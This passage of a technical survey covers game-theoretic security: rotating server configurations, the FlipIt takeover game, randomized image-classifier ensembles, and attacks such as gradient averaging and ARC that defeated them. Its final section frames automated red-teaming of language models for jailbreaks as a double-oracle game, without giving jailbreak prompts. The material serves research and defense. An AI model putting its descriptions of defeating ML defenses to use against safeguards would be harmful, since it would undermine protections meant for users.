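Better payoffs would not help against an attacker who can see which configuration is running. The covering bound assumes that he has to choose his exploit blind. If he has an exploit for every configuration and can identify the current one with probability r before striking, his chance of success is

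r + (1 − r)v.

With three unrelated configurations, v is 1/3. An attacker who can identify the configuration half the time succeeds two-thirds of the time, the same rate as if every exploit broke two of the three. If he can always identify it, rotation gives no protection unless the configuration changes before he can use that knowledge.

Accounting for switching costs can make the attacker's task easier. After the first deployment, Sengupta and colleagues recompute the best mix in each round, given the current configuration and the cost of leaving it. Moves with low switching costs become more likely than those with high ones, so an attacker who identifies the current configuration also learns something about the next.

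## How often to switch: stealthy takeover and the cost of change

A rotation plan gives the probability of each configuration, but the defender also has to decide how long to stay in each one. Switching too rarely gives the attacker time to break in, while switching too often wastes resources on changes that don't stop any attacks.

### A switching time worked by hand

Suppose that after every switch an attacker needs a hours to break in, and that the defender then loses L per hour until the next switch. Each switch costs s and ends any break-in. If she switches every T hours, her average cost per hour is

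s / T, if T is at most a, and

[s + L(T − a)] / T = L + (s − La) / T, if T is longer.

As long as T is below a, waiting longer spreads the cost of a switch over more hours and lets nobody in, so she should never switch more often than every a hours. Beyond that point, if s is smaller than La, every extra hour raises her average hourly cost, so she should switch every a hours, which gives an average of s/a. If s is larger than La, the average keeps falling as T grows, so she should never switch, and her average hourly cost is L.

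With a = 10 and L = 100, the average cost per hour is as follows.

| Hours between switches | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A switch costs 200 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 92 | 100 |
| A switch costs 1,500 | 300 | 150 | 125 | 112.5 | 105 | 100 |

A switch gives the defender at most ten safe hours, worth 1,000. If each switch costs 1,500, switching is never worthwhile, and even a compromise such as switching every 20 hours is worse than not switching at all.

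A regular schedule does no harm in this model, because the attacker starts work right after each switch and needs *a* hours even if he knows when the next switch will come. If the order of the configurations is also fixed, however, he can prepare the next exploit in advance, so the defender should choose the next configuration at random even if she switches at regular times.

### FlipIt

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyzes a game in which two players compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can seize it instantly at any time by paying a fixed cost, but neither sees who holds it until making a move. For the defender, a move might be resetting the password or reinstalling the server.

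A player's payoff is the fraction of time he or she holds the resource, minus the cost of moves per unit of time. Suppose both players move at regular intervals from a random starting time, the defender at rate α₀ and the attacker at a rate α₁ that is no higher. The attacker moves during a given defender interval with probability α₁/α₀, and on average he lands in the middle of it. He therefore holds the resource for a fraction α₁/(2α₀) of the time. If a move costs the defender k₀ and the attacker k₁, the payoffs are

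defender: 1 − α₁/(2α₀) − k₀α₀

attacker: α₁/(2α₀) − k₁α₁.

The attacker gains from moving only if the defender's interval between moves, 1/α₀, is longer than 2k₁, twice his cost per move. If her cost per move, k₀, is lower than his, she moves exactly once every 2k₁ in the Nash equilibrium, so he gains nothing however often he moves. He moves at the rate k₀/(2k₁²), at which she can't gain by moving more or less often.

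Suppose a move costs the defender as much as one hour of control and costs the attacker 1.5 hours. In equilibrium, the defender moves every 3 hours and the attacker every 4.5. The defender holds the resource two-thirds of the time, but her moves cost half of what that control is worth. If she can commit to a rate and let the attacker see it, she should move slightly more often than every 3 hours. Attacking then costs him more than it gains, so he drops out, and her payoff doubles from 0.33 to 0.67.

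Suppose that whenever the attacker moves, he learns when the defender last moved. Because she moves at regular intervals, he knows her whole schedule after one move. He then moves right after each of her moves and holds the resource almost continuously. To make him stop attacking, she has to move more often than every 1.5 hours, so that even a full interval of control is worth less than the cost of an attack.

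| Defender's schedule | Attacker | Share of time she holds the resource | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 hours | Moves every 4.5 hours, learns nothing | 67% | 0.33 |
| Slightly more often than every 3 hours | Knows her rate, drops out | 100% | 0.67 |
| Every 3 hours | Learns her last move | Almost 0% | −0.33 |
| Slightly more often than every 1.5 hours | Learns her last move, drops out | 100% | 0.33 |
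| Exponential gaps, 1.5 hours on average | Learns her last move, drops out | 100% | 0.33 |
| 1.6 hours, then an exponential gap of 1.1 on average | Learns her last move, drops out | 100% | 0.63 |

With exponential gaps, the chance that the defender moves in the next minute doesn't depend on when she last moved, so the attacker gains nothing by learning that time. In this example, exponential gaps are no better for her than a fast regular schedule. They help when moves cost too much for her to outpace the attacker. If moves cost both players the same, the fast regular schedule gives her a payoff of zero, while exponential gaps give her 0.13. Adding a fixed wait before each exponential gap raises her payoff further. The last row of the table comes from a simulation. Van Dijk and colleagues leave open which random schedule is best.

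Random timing also has a drawback. If the attacker gets no information about the defender's moves, regular intervals provably beat any other schedule of independent random gaps with the same average rate. An attack at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. The attacker gains 1.5 hours of control on average against regular 3-hour intervals, but 3 hours against exponentially distributed gaps with the same average. Later models often keep regular play. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which adds insiders to the game, does so partly because it makes the payoffs linear.

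Hiding the schedule is most useful against an attacker who must spend resources to find out whether the defender has moved. An attacker with a stolen key can often tell without extra effort that it has expired. Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015), in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, model an attacker who sees every defensive move at once but needs a random time to break in again, while the defender sees nothing. They prove that a regular schedule is a best response for the defender if the attacker draws his waiting times independently from one distribution.

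### Where to move and when

In FlipIt, every move by the defender costs the same. When she rotates among configurations, the cost depends on both the current configuration and the next one. A Markov game can represent this by treating each configuration as a state. In each state, the players' actions determine their payoffs and the probabilities of the next state, and the defender has a separate mixed strategy for each state.

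Li, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, let the defender choose two things whenever the system is in configuration i: the probability p_ij of moving to each configuration j, and the length τ_i of the period that follows. The attacker knows the previous configuration, so he knows the mix and when the period will end, but not which configuration is now running. He picks one exploit, which takes a random time ξ_j to work on configuration j. Against a single type of attacker, the defender's expected cost for the period is the sum over all j of

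p_ij × [C_j × E(τ_i − ξ_j)⁺ + m_ij],

where C_j is her loss per unit of time after a break-in, m_ij is the cost of moving from i to j, and (x)⁺ means x if it is positive and zero otherwise. She minimizes her total cost divided by total time. With a single configuration and a fixed attack time, this is the calculation worked by hand above.

Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Give each configuration a provisional value, which stands for the future cost of being there.
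2. For each configuration, try every period length on a grid. For each length, find the mix with the lowest cost per unit of time, counting the value of the configurations it leads to and assuming that every attacker type responds with its best exploit.
3. Replace the old values with the new ones, and subtract the value of one reference configuration from all of them to keep the numbers from growing.
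4. Repeat until all the values change by nearly the same amount.

Because periods differ in length, the algorithm first converts them into equal steps. It divides each period's cost by its length and lowers the per-step chance of leaving a configuration with a long period. Apart from error caused by the coarseness of the grid, the resulting plan comes as close to optimal as the user wants.

Li and colleagues tested it on the four web configurations that Sengupta and colleagues used in 2017, which combine Python or PHP with MySQL or PostgreSQL. Refreshing a configuration in place cost 2, and moving to another cost between 4 and 12. As before, a weight α multiplied these costs. With periods of fixed length and α up to 0.3, the new plan was almost the same as the 2017 plan, an even mix of the two PostgreSQL configurations. For α between 0.4 and 1.6, it moved to PHP with PostgreSQL and stayed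 there, at a much lower cost than the 2017 plan.

Li and colleagues attribute the saving to letting the mix depend on the current configuration. But a system that settles in one configuration has the same long-run cost as a plan that always chooses that configuration, and the 2017 model also allows such a plan. In that range, the saving must come from errors in the older solver, which uses an approximation of switching costs that Li and colleagues call inaccurate.

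When the defender could also choose the period, from 0.1 to 2.6 time units, all three methods, including uniform switching, chose the longest one for every α above 0.3. This follows from the rule in the hand calculation. In the test, an exploit's average attack time is 1 divided by its exploitability score, so an exploit with a score of 8 takes 0.125 units. Even at the highest possible loss rate of 10, cutting it off saves at most 1.25. The even PostgreSQL mix has an average switching cost of 7 per period, or 2.1 when weighted by α = 0.3, so longer periods are always better. The upper limit of 2.6 therefore set the result, and a higher limit would probably have led to rarer switches.

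### Learning the plan from simulated attacks

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games*, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) keep the timing of decisions fixed and let the defender learn where to move. Their model has several attacker types, as ARMOR's did, and a discount factor of 0.8, so a loss one round later counts for 80% as much as a loss now. Suppose a single move costs 10 and then saves 1.5 in every round, starting with the current one. Under Li and colleagues' long-run average, the move is worthwhile because a one-time cost averages out to zero. With the discount, the savings are worth only 1.5/(1 − 0.8) = 7.5, so the defender should stay where she is. The discount factor should therefore reflect how long the system will run and how long a round lasts.

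The learner keeps an estimate of the long-run payoff, called a Q-value, for every combination of configuration, defender action and attacker action. In each round it draws an attacker type, both sides act, and a simulator returns their payoffs and the next configuration. The learner moves the relevant estimates toward the payoff just received plus 0.8 times the value of the next configuration. It then solves a Stackelberg game with the estimates as payoffs to get a new mix. It must solve for all attacker types each time, because a change prompted by one type can lead another to switch exploits. Sengupta and Kambhampati prove that the method converges to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

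The learned plan gave the defender a higher payoff than uniform switching in all of the same four web configurations. It also beat the 2017 plan in the two configurations that plan uses. Another learner, which did not account for an adaptive attacker, did worse than uniform switching in one configuration. Whenever this learner moved toward a better option, the attacker changed exploits and made that option bad. Training the learned plan took about 151 seconds, compared with more than an hour for a method that looked for Nash equilibria.

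These tests used a simulated attacker, because learning would require far too many real attacks. The simulator's payoffs came from the severity scores and switching costs of the 2017 study, so the quality of the learned plan depends on how accurate those numbers are.

Recent work lets the defender respond to suspicion instead of a clock. In *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025), the players act when their belief about the system's state passes a threshold. The probability of acting is

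1 / (1 + exp(−K(b − θ))),

where b is the belief, θ the threshold and K the steepness. With θ = 0.6 and K = 10, a player acts 27% of the time at a belief of 0.5 and 73% of the time at 0.7. The two sides take turns learning a best response to each other's current policy. This could save many unnecessary switches, but only if the defender gets some evidence of a break-in, which FlipIt's defender does not have before she moves.

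*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the related problem of dividing limited defensive effort among vulnerabilities. Its penalty depends on how much the defender changes her policy, whereas earlier work counted only how often she changed it. A similar penalty would suit a rotation in which changing one layer of a system takes fewer resources than replacing all of it.

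### What a switch costs on a real network

Measurements of switching costs are scarcer than models that use them. *MTD-Playground* (2026) compares a small network of containers with and without a moving-target defense. With the defense, the network controller used 1.49 times as much processor time and 1.47 times as much memory. The delay between the web server and the application server was 1.97 times as long, but the delay between the application server and the database was only 0.35 times as long. Moving a target should not speed up a connection by itself, so other differences between the two set-ups probably affected the results.

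The study's cost index, the geometric mean of these figures and three throughput measures, is about 1.05. That makes the overhead look negligible, although a user waiting for the application server would notice the doubled delay. The ratios are also identical for every switching interval tested, so they cannot be used to estimate how much the overhead rises when a defender switches twice as often, which the hand calculation requires.

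### When the preparation time is unknown

Zhang et al. and Li et al. both assume that the defender knows the distribution of attack times. She will rarely have good data on it, since a stealthy attacker does not reveal when he got in.

If the preparation time varies at random, switching is still worthwhile whenever s is less than L times the average preparation time, whatever the distribution. The best interval depends on the distribution, though sometimes only slightly. With s = 200, L = 100 and an exponential preparation time that averages 10 hours, the best interval is about 8.2 hours. Switching every 10 hours costs 57 per hour, compared with 56 at the best interval. The hand calculation's cost of 20 per hour is far too low, because many attacks now succeed in less than 10 hours.

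When the preparation time is fixed, overestimating it is worse for the defender than underestimating it. If it is really 10 hours, planning for 8 costs her 25 per hour and planning for 12 costs her 33. If she knows only a lower limit, she can cap her cost by switching at that interval. With a lower limit of 5 hours, this guarantees a cost of at most 40 per hour. If the limit is 2 hours or less, no schedule guarantees a lower cost than never switching.

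The preparation time also shrinks if the attacker has already built exploits for every configuration, since he then only needs to find out which one is running. *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* (2026) audited two rotations on live cloud systems and found that both hid the current configuration less well than their nominal level implied, because configurations respond at slightly different speeds. An attacker can average many measurements to detect a small difference, so leaving a configuration in place longer helps him identify it as well as exploit it. The study recommends rotating only among configurations whose response times are hard to tell apart. Its guarantee covers one observation at a time, and it argues, but does not prove, that limiting the length of each stay protects against averaging.

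According to *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026), a defender trained against a fixed set of attacker actions may perform worse as attackers acquire new ones. The paper proposes training attackers on the new actions first, then adapting the defender to them.

In the hand calculation, if the preparation time falls from 10 hours to 2, the best achievable cost rises from 20 per hour to 100, and below 2 hours the defender should stop switching. Lowering the cost of each switch helps her at any preparation time. If a switch costs 50 instead of 200, switching remains worthwhile until the attacker needs less than half an hour to prepare. FlipIt leads to the same advice, and van Dijk and colleagues recommend virtual machines, which a defender can rebuild from a clean copy at far lower cost than a physical server.

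## Randomized image classifiers and the attacks that defeated them

Rebuilding a server takes time and money, but a defender whose configurations are neural networks can switch between them with very little of either. She can train several networks for the same task and pick one at random for each input. Researchers have tested this idea on image classifiers, which have a flaw that attackers can exploit much like a software bug.

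An attacker can change a picture's pixels too slightly for people to notice and still make a network mislabel a picture it had labeled correctly. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Many tests use CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures in ten classes, and let the attacker change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues tested an ordinary network that labeled 88% of the original pictures correctly, but none after an attack within this limit.

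The standard attack, projected gradient descent, changes a picture in many small steps. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient, which measures how changing each pixel would affect the network's error. He then moves the picture slightly in the direction that increases the error, bringing it back within the limit if necessary. Adversarial training, the defense that has held up best, trains the network on such pictures with their correct labels. In the same tests, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy (the share of pictures labeled correctly under attack) of 42%.

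### Drawing a network for each picture

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) treats the choice of network as a Stackelberg game and solves it with the same mathematical program used for the Los Angeles checkpoints. Some users are honest and want correct labels, and others are attackers who submit altered pictures. If there are no attackers, the defender always uses the most accurate network. As attackers become more common, she starts to choose among networks at random.

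The defender has three networks of different designs for classifying handwritten digits. The attacker has three attacks, each built to fool one of the networks. The table gives the percentage of pictures on which each attack succeeds.

| Network in use | Attack on the convolutional network | Attack on the multilayer perceptron | Attack on the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88 | 52 | 25 |
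| Multilayer perceptron | 64 | 98 | 62 |
| Recurrent | 64 | 76 | 90 |
| Each a third of the time | 72 | 75 | 59 |
| Best mix (27%, 6%, 67%) | 71 | 71 | 71 |

The best mix makes all three attacks equally good for the attacker, just as the best guard schedule makes the targets equally good. It lowers the attacker's success rate to 71%, from 88% against the best single network. In a similar test with six networks and larger photographs, the mix had a robust accuracy of 42%, compared with 22% for the best single network.

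A third test used adversarially trained networks. The paper gives an error rate of about 24% for the mix and 20% for the best single network. This can't be right, because the best mix can always put all its weight on the best network and so do at least as well. The paper's payoff table gives 16% for the best mix and 23% for uniform switching, so the 24% may be the error rate for uniform switching. The strongest attack in that test was tried on only 20 pictures.

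A more serious problem with all three tests is that every attack targeted a single network, so nobody looked for a change that would fool several at once. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) raised this objection to choosing randomly among three to six networks that the attacker knows. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) also reduces the problem to a finite table of known attacks and defenses and solves it by linear programming. As with the rotating servers, such a solution is only as good as the list of attacks.

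In a more general argument, Pinot and colleagues model classification as a zero-sum game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering pictures, and prove that it has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. If the defender retrains her network against the best attack, a different attack becomes best. They also prove that the defender can improve on any fixed classifier by sometimes using a second one, chosen as the best response to attacks on the first.

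In their illustration, an attacker can push 8 points across the border between two classes. Moving the border, as adversarial training does, reduces the number to 7. Choosing at random between the original classifier and one that labels the disputed zone the other way leaves 2 points that the attacker can always push across and 9 that he can push across half the time, for an average of 6.5.

Pinot and colleagues' practical method trains the first network adversarially, then trains the second in the ordinary way on pictures altered to fool the first. The mix used the second network 20% of the time. They reported a robust accuracy of 55% on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 40% and 26%. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures fell by only three points.

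### When mixing two networks helps

Suppose the defender draws the first network with probability p and the second otherwise. The attacker knows p and both networks, but not which one was drawn. His chance of success on each picture depends on whether a small change to it can fool the first network, the second, or both.

| Share of pictures | What the attacker can do | His chance of success |
|---|---|---|
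| 10% | Fool only the first network | p |
| 10% | Fool only the second network | 1 − p |
| 20% | Fool either network, but not both with the same change | The larger of p and 1 − p |
| 10% | Fool both with one change | 1 |
| 50% | Fool neither | 0 |

If the defender uses one network with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, the attacker's success rate over all pictures is 20% plus 20% times the larger of p and 1 − p. That is 40% if the defender always uses the same network and 30% with an even mix.

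The gain comes entirely from the third group, where he has to guess which network he will face and is wrong half the time. That group is 20% of the total, so she saves 10 points. Her gain on one of the first two groups cancels her loss on the other, and the draw makes no difference in the fourth.

To claim this gain, a defender therefore has to show that the third group exists. If a better attack finds a common change for those pictures, they move to the fourth group, and the even mix fails on 40%, the same as either network alone. A weak attack that misses common changes will make the mix look better than it is.

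### Averaging over the draw

Many early randomized defenses altered the image or the network at random instead of choosing from a short list of networks. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) resized each image to a random size and added random padding. In its tests, iterative attacks often succeeded against the unprotected networks but had almost no effect on the protected ones, because the attacker computed gradients for one random pattern and the defense then used another.

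Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, removed this obstacle by averaging. Their attacker knows the network and the defense but not the random draw. At each step he does the following:

1. He draws a number of random patterns himself, using the defender's own probabilities.
2. He computes the gradient for each pattern.
3. He averages these gradients and moves the picture in the direction of the average.

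Changing the image along the gradient averaged over the random patterns increases the network's expected error over all of them, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The network misclassifies the resulting image under most patterns, so the attacker does not need to know which one it will use. Against random resizing, this attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 machine learning conference whose creators claimed they could resist an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on making gradients useless or misleading, through randomness or other means. The team's attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), Sharad and Karame similarly found in their own experiments that randomization could work against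 attackers with little or partial knowledge of the classifier but did not stop one with full knowledge.

### A compromise that fools neither network

Pinot and colleagues used an averaging attack. With only two networks, they could compute the exact average instead of sampling. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this was the wrong attack for a mix of a few networks.

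Suppose the attacker may move a picture a distance of 1 in any direction. Moving it 0.9 east fools the first network, and moving it 0.9 north fools the second. If the defender uses each network half the time, the averaged gradient points northeast. Moving the picture 1 northeast takes it only 0.71 east and 0.71 north, which fools neither network. A tester who relies on this attack counts the picture as safe, but an attacker who moves it east succeeds half the time. If the two networks' weak directions are exactly opposite, the gradients can cancel, and the picture does not move.

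Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), takes the networks one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. It finds the nearest point at which that network's label switches and adjusts the change to the image toward that point. It keeps the adjustment only if the expected accuracy of the whole mix does not rise. For simple linear classifiers, they prove that ARC always finds a harmful change if one exists and every classifier labels the original correctly, and that the averaging attack has no such guarantee. For deep networks, ARC treats each network as linear over each small step.

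They trained random pairs by Pinot and colleagues' method and measured their robust accuracy under both attacks.

| Pictures | One adversarially trained network | Random pair, averaging attack | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mean of five network designs | 49.5% | 60.7% | 44.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

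The random pair had seemed about 11 points better than a single network on CIFAR-10, but it turned out to be about 5 points worse. The defender did best by always using the first network.

Restarting an attack from ten random points should make it stronger, but against one random pair of networks it made the averaging attack slightly weaker, and accuracy rose from 61.1% to 63.0%. The restarts found image changes with a higher average error, but a higher average error does not mean that more networks are wrong. The earlier testers could have noticed this problem from the odd result.

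Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks that another method had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network labeled about 87% of pictures correctly when the attack targeted one of the others, but almost none when the attack targeted it. These results resemble the ideal case, in which no change can fool more than one network and a uniform mix is right at least two-thirds of the time on pictures that all three normally get right. But the averaging attack reduced the mix's accuracy to 43.4%, and ARC reduced it to 14.9%, which means that about 2.6 of the three networks, on average, mislabeled each picture. So a single change may fool several networks even if attacks on one rarely fool the others.

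### What a random mix can still offer

In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023), the same researchers worked out when a mix of two networks can help at all. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of pictures on which each network fails alone, and let c be the share in the third group of the earlier table. The even mix then fails on

(η₁ + η₂ − c) / 2.

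An even mix fails less often than the better network exactly when c is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. If the networks fail on 40% and 70% of pictures and c is 20%, the even mix fails on 45%, so the defender should always use the first network.

Either an even mix or the better network alone always does at least as well as any uneven mix. The failure rate is linear in p between one half and 1, so it is lowest at one of those two values. The same reasoning applies between 0 and one half. Defending vulnerable servers can require uneven weights because exploits may differ in value, but here every misclassified picture counts the same.

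Pinot and colleagues' pair was a poor candidate because the second network had only ordinary training and, as Dbouk and Shanbhag note, an attacker could always fool it. The 55% accuracy that Pinot and colleagues reported could not have been correct. An attacker can fool an adversarially trained network like their first one on 58% of pictures, and on those the mix is right at most 20% of the time. On the other 42%, the attacker can fool the second network, and the mix is right at most 80% of the time. The mix's accuracy is therefore at most 0.58 × 0.2 + 0.42 × 0.8, or about 45%.

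Two networks that each fail on 40% of pictures can at best form a mix that fails on 20%. They reach that limit only if the same pictures can be changed to fool either network, but no single change to a picture fools both. Dbouk and Shanbhag consider it very difficult to get close to this limit in practice, because changes that fool one network tend to fool others.

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed a new training method, BARRE, to save computing power. An ordinary ensemble runs all its networks on every picture and combines their answers, which takes four to five times as much computing as a single network, while a random mix runs only one network per picture. They report that BARRE is about as robust as adversarial training and the best ordinary ensembles but uses a fraction of their computing power. It still needs memory for all the networks.

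Pinot and colleagues' proof assumed that the attacker does not randomize. Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2022 paper reports that *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption and still finds reasons to randomize. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues studied the question further in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023).

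With two labels, a fixed rule can do as well as a random choice between networks. Suppose the two networks from the first table decide whether a picture contains a stop sign, and the defender replaces the even mix with a rule that reports a sign if either network sees one. To hide a sign, the attacker needs one change that fools both networks, which exists for 10% of pictures. To create a false sign, the attacker needs to fool only one network, which is possible for 50%. If half the pictures contain signs and each group of pictures is equally common in both halves, the rule fails on 30%, the same as the even mix. The opposite rule, which requires both networks to see a sign, also fails on 30%. If the groups are not equally common in both halves, the two rules' failure rates still average to the even mix's rate, so at least one rule does as well or better.

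This does not contradict Pinot and colleagues' theorem that some mix beats any fixed classifier, because the fixed rule here is a new classifier that combines both networks. That rule has to run both networks every time, so the mix still takes less computation. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for removing the randomness from classifiers that add noise to their inputs, while keeping their performance.

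### Attackers who try again

A fixed rule has another advantage over a random one: it always gives the same picture the same label, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. In the two-network example, an even mix fails on 30% of pictures when the attacker has one try. If the defender draws a network afresh for each try, the mix fails on 40% after two tries, the same as either network alone. It fails on 45% after three, and the rate approaches 50% with more tries.

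An attacker can submit the same picture to a randomized classifier repeatedly until it is mislabeled. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If the classifier draws fresh randomness for each query and labels the picture correctly with probability p, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. A version that draws its randomness once and keeps it is just as accurate on average on the first try, and repeated tries do not lower its accuracy.

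They demonstrated the effect on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They compared a version with fixed noise to one with random noise. The random version's accuracy fell as the attacker repeated his attempts, even with the 100 copies that the original method used, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed the same.

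Using the same noise every time might help an attacker who designs changes to the image around it. Lucas and colleagues tested this on three published defenses, using an attacker with full knowledge of each one. Randomized smoothing was equally robust with fixed and random noise once it used about five or more noisy copies of the image. A second defense, which adds noise and then refines the image, was nearly as robust with fixed noise as with random noise.

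The third, DiffPure, adds noise and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, aiming to remove the attacker's change too. Its robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two patterns and 88% when the noise was fully random. Alternating among three patterns did as well as full randomness. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from removing the noise. The test does not show whether the remaining 21 points are a real benefit of changing the noise or whether the attack works poorly against noise that changes between steps.

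Randomized defenses are often hard to evaluate. Evaluators can't easily check whether the gradients are useful, because random noise makes them uneven anyway. With other defenses, evaluators can run attacks that use only the network's outputs. If these do better than attacks that use gradients, the gradients are probably misleading. Random outputs weaken these attacks too, so evaluators lose this check. They often have to design a new attack for each kind of randomness, as Dbouk and Shanbhag did. Lucas and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who proposes a randomized defense also test a version with the randomness fixed.

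An evaluator can test a fixed version of a defense by brute force, trying every point on a grid in a one- to six-dimensional slice through the space of possible changes to a picture. If the grid finds errors that the gradient attack misses, the defense is masking weaknesses from that attack. Lucas and colleagues tried this on a fixed defense that other researchers had already broken. A single run of the gradient attack found 63% of the pictures known to be vulnerable, while the grid found 95%. On an unprotected network, the figures were 92% and 98%.

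They accept that randomness helps in some settings, such as when an attacker knows nothing about the network and has to learn from its answers. Randomized smoothing can also come with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the label, but the guarantee no longer holds if the noise patterns are fixed and the attacker knows them.

Researchers were still proposing randomized ensembles in 2026. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, lists classifier randomization among its keywords. *CEAR* (2026) trains several networks on noisy images, adds noise to their outputs to obfuscate the gradients, and combines their answers by voting. The defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 also obfuscated gradients, so a tester would need to average over CEAR's noise before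 trusting any measured robustness. CEAR also extends the mathematical guarantee of randomized smoothing to ensembles, and a valid guarantee holds however strong the attack is.

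## Automated red-teaming as a game: growing the set of attacks and defenses

A mix of servers or image classifiers is only as good as the list of attacks used to compute it. With a language model, the developer is the defender and adds safeguards to stop the model from giving harmful help. The attacker looks for a jailbreak, an input that gets such help anyway. Nobody can list all the attacks, because any text might be a jailbreak.

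Developers red-team their models by searching for jailbreaks themselves, and some train other models to do the searching. This resembles an older method for games with too many moves to list. The method starts with a few moves and adds others only when a player would gain from them.

### Growing a game from one move

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, call the method the double oracle algorithm. An oracle here is any procedure that takes the opponent's mix and returns a best response to it. For a zero-sum game, the steps are these:

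1. Give each player a few moves, or just one.
2. Solve the small game in which the players have only those moves.
3. Find each player's best response to the other's mix, searching all the moves in the full game.
4. Add both responses to the small game and repeat until neither player gains by switching.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how this works if both players start with only rock. A win pays 1 and a loss costs 1.

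| Round | Moves in the small game | Solution of the small game | Best response in the full game | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | Any | 0 |

In a finite game, the process has to end, because every round except the last adds at least one new move. When it ends, the oracles have searched every move and found nothing better, so each mix is a best response to the other and the pair is an equilibrium. If the game also had a thousand moves that lose to all of rock, paper and scissors, the method would still finish in three rounds without adding any of them.

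Each round also bounds the value of the game. The attacker's payoff from his best response to the defender's current mix is the most she can lose with that mix, and his payoff when she best responds to his current mix is the least he can expect from it. The value lies between these two payoffs, so she can stop early once the gap is small enough. The gap may not shrink every round; in rock-paper-scissors it stays at 2 for two rounds and then falls to 0.

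McMahan and colleagues used the double oracle method to plan a robot's path past hidden sensors. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, it took 18.3 seconds and 30 rounds, while solving the whole game directly took 8,713 seconds, though the direct method was also short of memory. The double oracle saves more time when the solution needs fewer moves. If it adds every move, it takes longer than solving the full game directly. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) shows that the number of rounds can grow exponentially in some games that unfold over many steps, though some of its results assume an unlucky choice of best responses.

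The guarantee also depends on the oracles finding best responses. Suppose both players' searches overlook scissors. In the second round, the best response they find to paper is paper itself, which gains nothing, so the method stops and reports an equilibrium. Anyone who knows about scissors can then beat either player every time. If a search always came within a known amount δ of the best response's payoff, the true gain from switching could exceed the reported gain by at most δ, but δ is unknown when the search is a training run for a neural network.

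### Checkpoints on the roads of Mumbai

After the attacks of 2008, police in Mumbai began placing a limited number of checkpoints on the city's roads. In a game model of this problem, the attacker chooses a whole route from the coast to a target, and the defender chooses a set of roads to block. Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011) calculate in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* that a network of only 20 junctions, each linked to all the others, has about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ routes and about 2 billion ways to place five checkpoints.

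The airport solvers avoided listing rosters by working with coverage probabilities, but that approach fails when an attacker passes several places where he could be caught. In one of the paper's examples, three parallel roads lead to a target worth 1, and a single road continues from there to a target worth 2. The defender has two checkpoints. An earlier method covers each of the first three roads 60% of the time and the last road 20%, and adds these figures to conclude that it stops 80% of attacks on the second target. But on some days both checkpoints are on the attacker's route, and the sum counts those days twice. The defender actually stops about 73%, so the attacker expects 0.53 instead of the predicted 0.4, while the best plan limits him to 0.44. (The paper's text gives a loss of at least 0.8, evidently a slip, since its general formula gives 0.53.)

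The researchers' program, RUGGED, applies the double oracle to this game. Finding a best response is NP-hard for both players, but RUGGED finds exact best responses by solving mixed-integer programs. On a map of southern Mumbai with 252 junctions, it took 17 seconds to place one checkpoint and about nine and a half hours to place four. On an artificial network, its error fell to within 1% of the highest target value after about 210 rounds, and it reached the exact solution after 310.

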